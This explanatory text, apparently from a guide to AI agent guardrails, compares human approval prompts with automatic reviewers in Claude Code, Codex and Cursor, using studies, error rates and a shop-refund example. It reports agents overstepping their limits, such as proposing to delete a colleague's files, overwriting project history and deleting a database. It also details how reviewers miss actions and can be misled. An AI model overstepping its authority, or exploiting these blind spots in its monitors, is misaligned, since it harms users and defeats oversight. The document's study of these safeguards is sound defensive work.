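If a wrong refund outside the limit would cost €45, the limit pays for itself when it prevents at least one such refund in about every 560 requests. Past losses may be a poor guide, because a customer who discovers that the agent will refund other people's orders can do this many times in a day. The limit on whose orders the agent may refund should therefore be stricter than this average suggests, while the shop could be more generous with small sums such as postage.

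## Human approval and automatic review of each call

Permissions alone can't determine whether the shop owes a particular refund, because that requires judging the case. Before it runs the call, the harness can ask a person or a second model to make that judgement. Both kinds of review are guardrails, meaning checks outside the acting model that can block, change or hold a tool call.

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, in which a model reviews the calls instead. Anthropic justified the change with data on how people answer approval prompts.

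### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the calls are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They have to read a plan to reject it, even if they just want a different approach.

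Approval fatigue is the habit of approving without reading, which sets in after many prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the script does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust.

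### The study with 1,053 testers

To measure how often people notice a dangerous call, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The study recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

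| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Some of that drop may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

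Anthropic studied its own product and published the results as it made that product the default. The testers worked in an artificial codebase, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. They knew they were being assessed, but not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual or more eager to finish the coding task. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study provides little evidence about calls whose danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this study. These limits are unlikely to explain a 75-point gap, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of what developers would catch in their own production systems.

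Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model.

People did better in a test with fewer and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. In another group, a model passed all seven to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.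 A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants may have wanted some of the unrequested actions they approved, since nearly everybody approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

### How auto mode reviews a call

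Auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier, a model whose only job is to allow or block. Anthropic describes the process for Claude Code:

1. Fixed rules come first. Tools that only read, for example, run without review.
2. For calls that need a judgement, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the tool results.
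3. In the first stage, the classifier answers yes or no with a single token. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs.
4. If it flags the call, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the second stage also blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

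Leaving out the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a call, and leaving out tool results keeps the classifier from seeing text such as the courier's note. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at judging overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

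The refund for order A-1042 shows a drawback of this design. Suppose a similar classifier reviews a call to refund €83 after the customer has written "Please refund it." The classifier has the customer's request and the refund amount but not the order record, so it can't check the amount against the lamp's price of €38.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. A false alarm is a harmless call that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous call that it allows.

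| | False alarms in 10,000 real calls | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would interrupt about 850 of the 10,000 calls. The second stage reduces this to about 40, but it also allows some dangerous calls that the first stage had flagged. It can't make up for these by catching dangerous calls that the first stage missed, because it never receives them.

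In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. If the classifier missed nine of them, the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the margin of error for a proportion, gives this 95% interval:

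```
(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p = 9/52,  n = 52,  z = 1.96    gives    9% to 30%
```

This interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same 52 cases, so the results are probably better than they would be on new cases.

Since March, Anthropic has also started giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after changes like this, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

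### Ten dangerous calls in 10,000

As with the scanner for tool descriptions, most alarms are false if real dangers are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten of them are dangerous. With the March rates, the two stages together give:

```
correct blocks  =     10 × 0.83   ≈  8
misses          =     10 × 0.17   ≈  2
false alarms    =  9,990 × 0.004  ≈ 40
```

If ten of the calls are dangerous, only about one block in six stops a dangerous call. If 100 are dangerous, about two blocks in three do. Ten is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share.

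A person who checked all 10,000 calls and noticed danger as often as the testers did would catch one or two of the ten dangerous ones. Sending every block to a person would bring back approval fatigue, because most of the 48 blocks would be mistakes. Auto mode's false alarms cause little disruption because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

The same numbers show when the second stage is worth having. The first stage alone would miss 0.7 of the ten dangerous calls and raise about 849 false alarms. Adding the second stage therefore costs about one more miss and saves about 809 false alarms:

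```
extra misses        =     10 × (0.17 − 0.066)   ≈ 1.04
false alarms saved  =  9,990 × (0.085 − 0.004)  ≈ 809
809 / 1.04 ≈ 780
```

If a false alarm costs €1 in delay, the second stage is worth using as long as a missed call costs less than about €780 on average. A wrong refund costs far less than that, but losing a production database costs far more. An operator might therefore want to use only the stricter first stage for a few dangerous tools.

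### When nobody has stated the rule

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, compared with the 17% Anthropic reported. The paper attributes the gap to the different workload.

A tool call can be hard to review when the user's request doesn't state the limits of what the agent may do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). In one task, a user asks for old experiment files to be deleted. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

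The three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of such actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result, so the high rates were due more to missing instructions than to poor judgement. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the missing rule to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Misses without the rule | Misses with it | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with it |
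|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models were no substitute for the rule. With a stronger model from the same company, the Codex and Qwen reviewers missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. These refusals also led it to block far more harmless calls.

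The rule helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rule in the request, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. This is a best case because the researchers took the rules from the answer key. A shop has to write its own, and could start with "Refund only the items that the customer reports as damaged."

The reviewer may also need the tool results to apply a rule. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, adding tool results reduced misses from 9% to 2% when the rule was stated, but didn't reduce them when it wasn't. For the €83 refund, the reviewer would need both the shop's rule and the price of the lamp.

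### The reviewers from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, and its reviewer judges only requests to exceed the sandbox's limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way four times and asked the user three times.

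The Codex reviewer has more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it also receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look things up but not change anything. It can therefore check who owns a file, but hostile text in a tool result can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into wrong approvals, and they don't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees.

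The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer, also called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that it can open files before it decides, because a command that runs a script is only as safe as the script. They also ran the same cases several times and took mixed decisions, such as six approvals and four blocks for the same action, as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

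| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives besides the pending call | User messages and earlier calls | The same, plus tool results and the agent's visible messages | The user's request and the files it chooses to open |
| Published blocking rate | 0.4% of harmless calls | About 1% of reviewed calls | About 4% of reviewed calls |
| Published misses of overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | None |

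These figures can't be used to rank the products. The companies count different calls, and synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. A high approval rate also doesn't show that the approvals were right.

### Which calls a person should decide

Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can hardly inspect or control. A developer can avoid this choice by sending only a few kinds of calls to a person. For example, according to Anthropic, Claude Code applies explicit "ask" rules before its automatic classifier.

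Irreversible calls are the obvious candidates for human approval, and they seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classified 21.5% of tools as irreversible, but agents presumably use those tools less often than read-only ones. If only irreversible calls needed approval, a rate of 0.8% would mean eight prompts per 1,000 calls.

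*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published to promote the feature, describes similar limits at companies that use auto mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The classifier should refuse to send secrets or code outside the organisation, even if the user asks. Users who still want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

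Instead of approving each call, a user can watch the agent and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting works when a task drifts off course slowly, but it would hardly have helped PocketOS, where an agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

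The shop also has to decide whom to ask for approval. Coding agents ask the user, who usually owns the files at risk. The shop's customer doesn't own the money and would gain from approving a refund of €83. The customer can explain the request, but a clerk should decide whether the shop owes the refund.

### What the prompt should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of an approval prompt affects the user's decision. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor, a request that looks fine on its own. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

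| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the adjusted difference from the full log could be anywhere from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The statement didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

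Hossain and colleagues recommend that a prompt quote the user's request, show the exact call, state its combined effect and link each claim to evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that it should show whether the action can be undone. For a clerk, a prompt about order A-1042 could look like this:

```
Request:   "The lamp in order A-1042 arrived broken. Please refund it."
Call:      refund_order, order A-1042, reason "damaged", no amount
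Effect:    pays the customer €83 (lamp €38, kettle €45)
Undo:      only if the customer sends the money back
Evidence:  [order record]  [customer's message]

[Approve this call]   [Reject]
```

The harness should calculate the call's effect from the order record instead of letting the agent describe it. The approval should apply only to that exact call, so if the agent then changes the amount, the harness has to request approval again.

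Such a prompt takes about twice as long to read as a short description. At the speeds in the table, eight detailed prompts per 1,000 calls would take under five minutes, while 1,000 short ones would take four and a half hours. The clerk may still do worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. Half of the volunteers' decisions concerned unsafe actions, whereas a clerk who sees one wrong refund in several hundred will find it much easier to stop reading the prompts.
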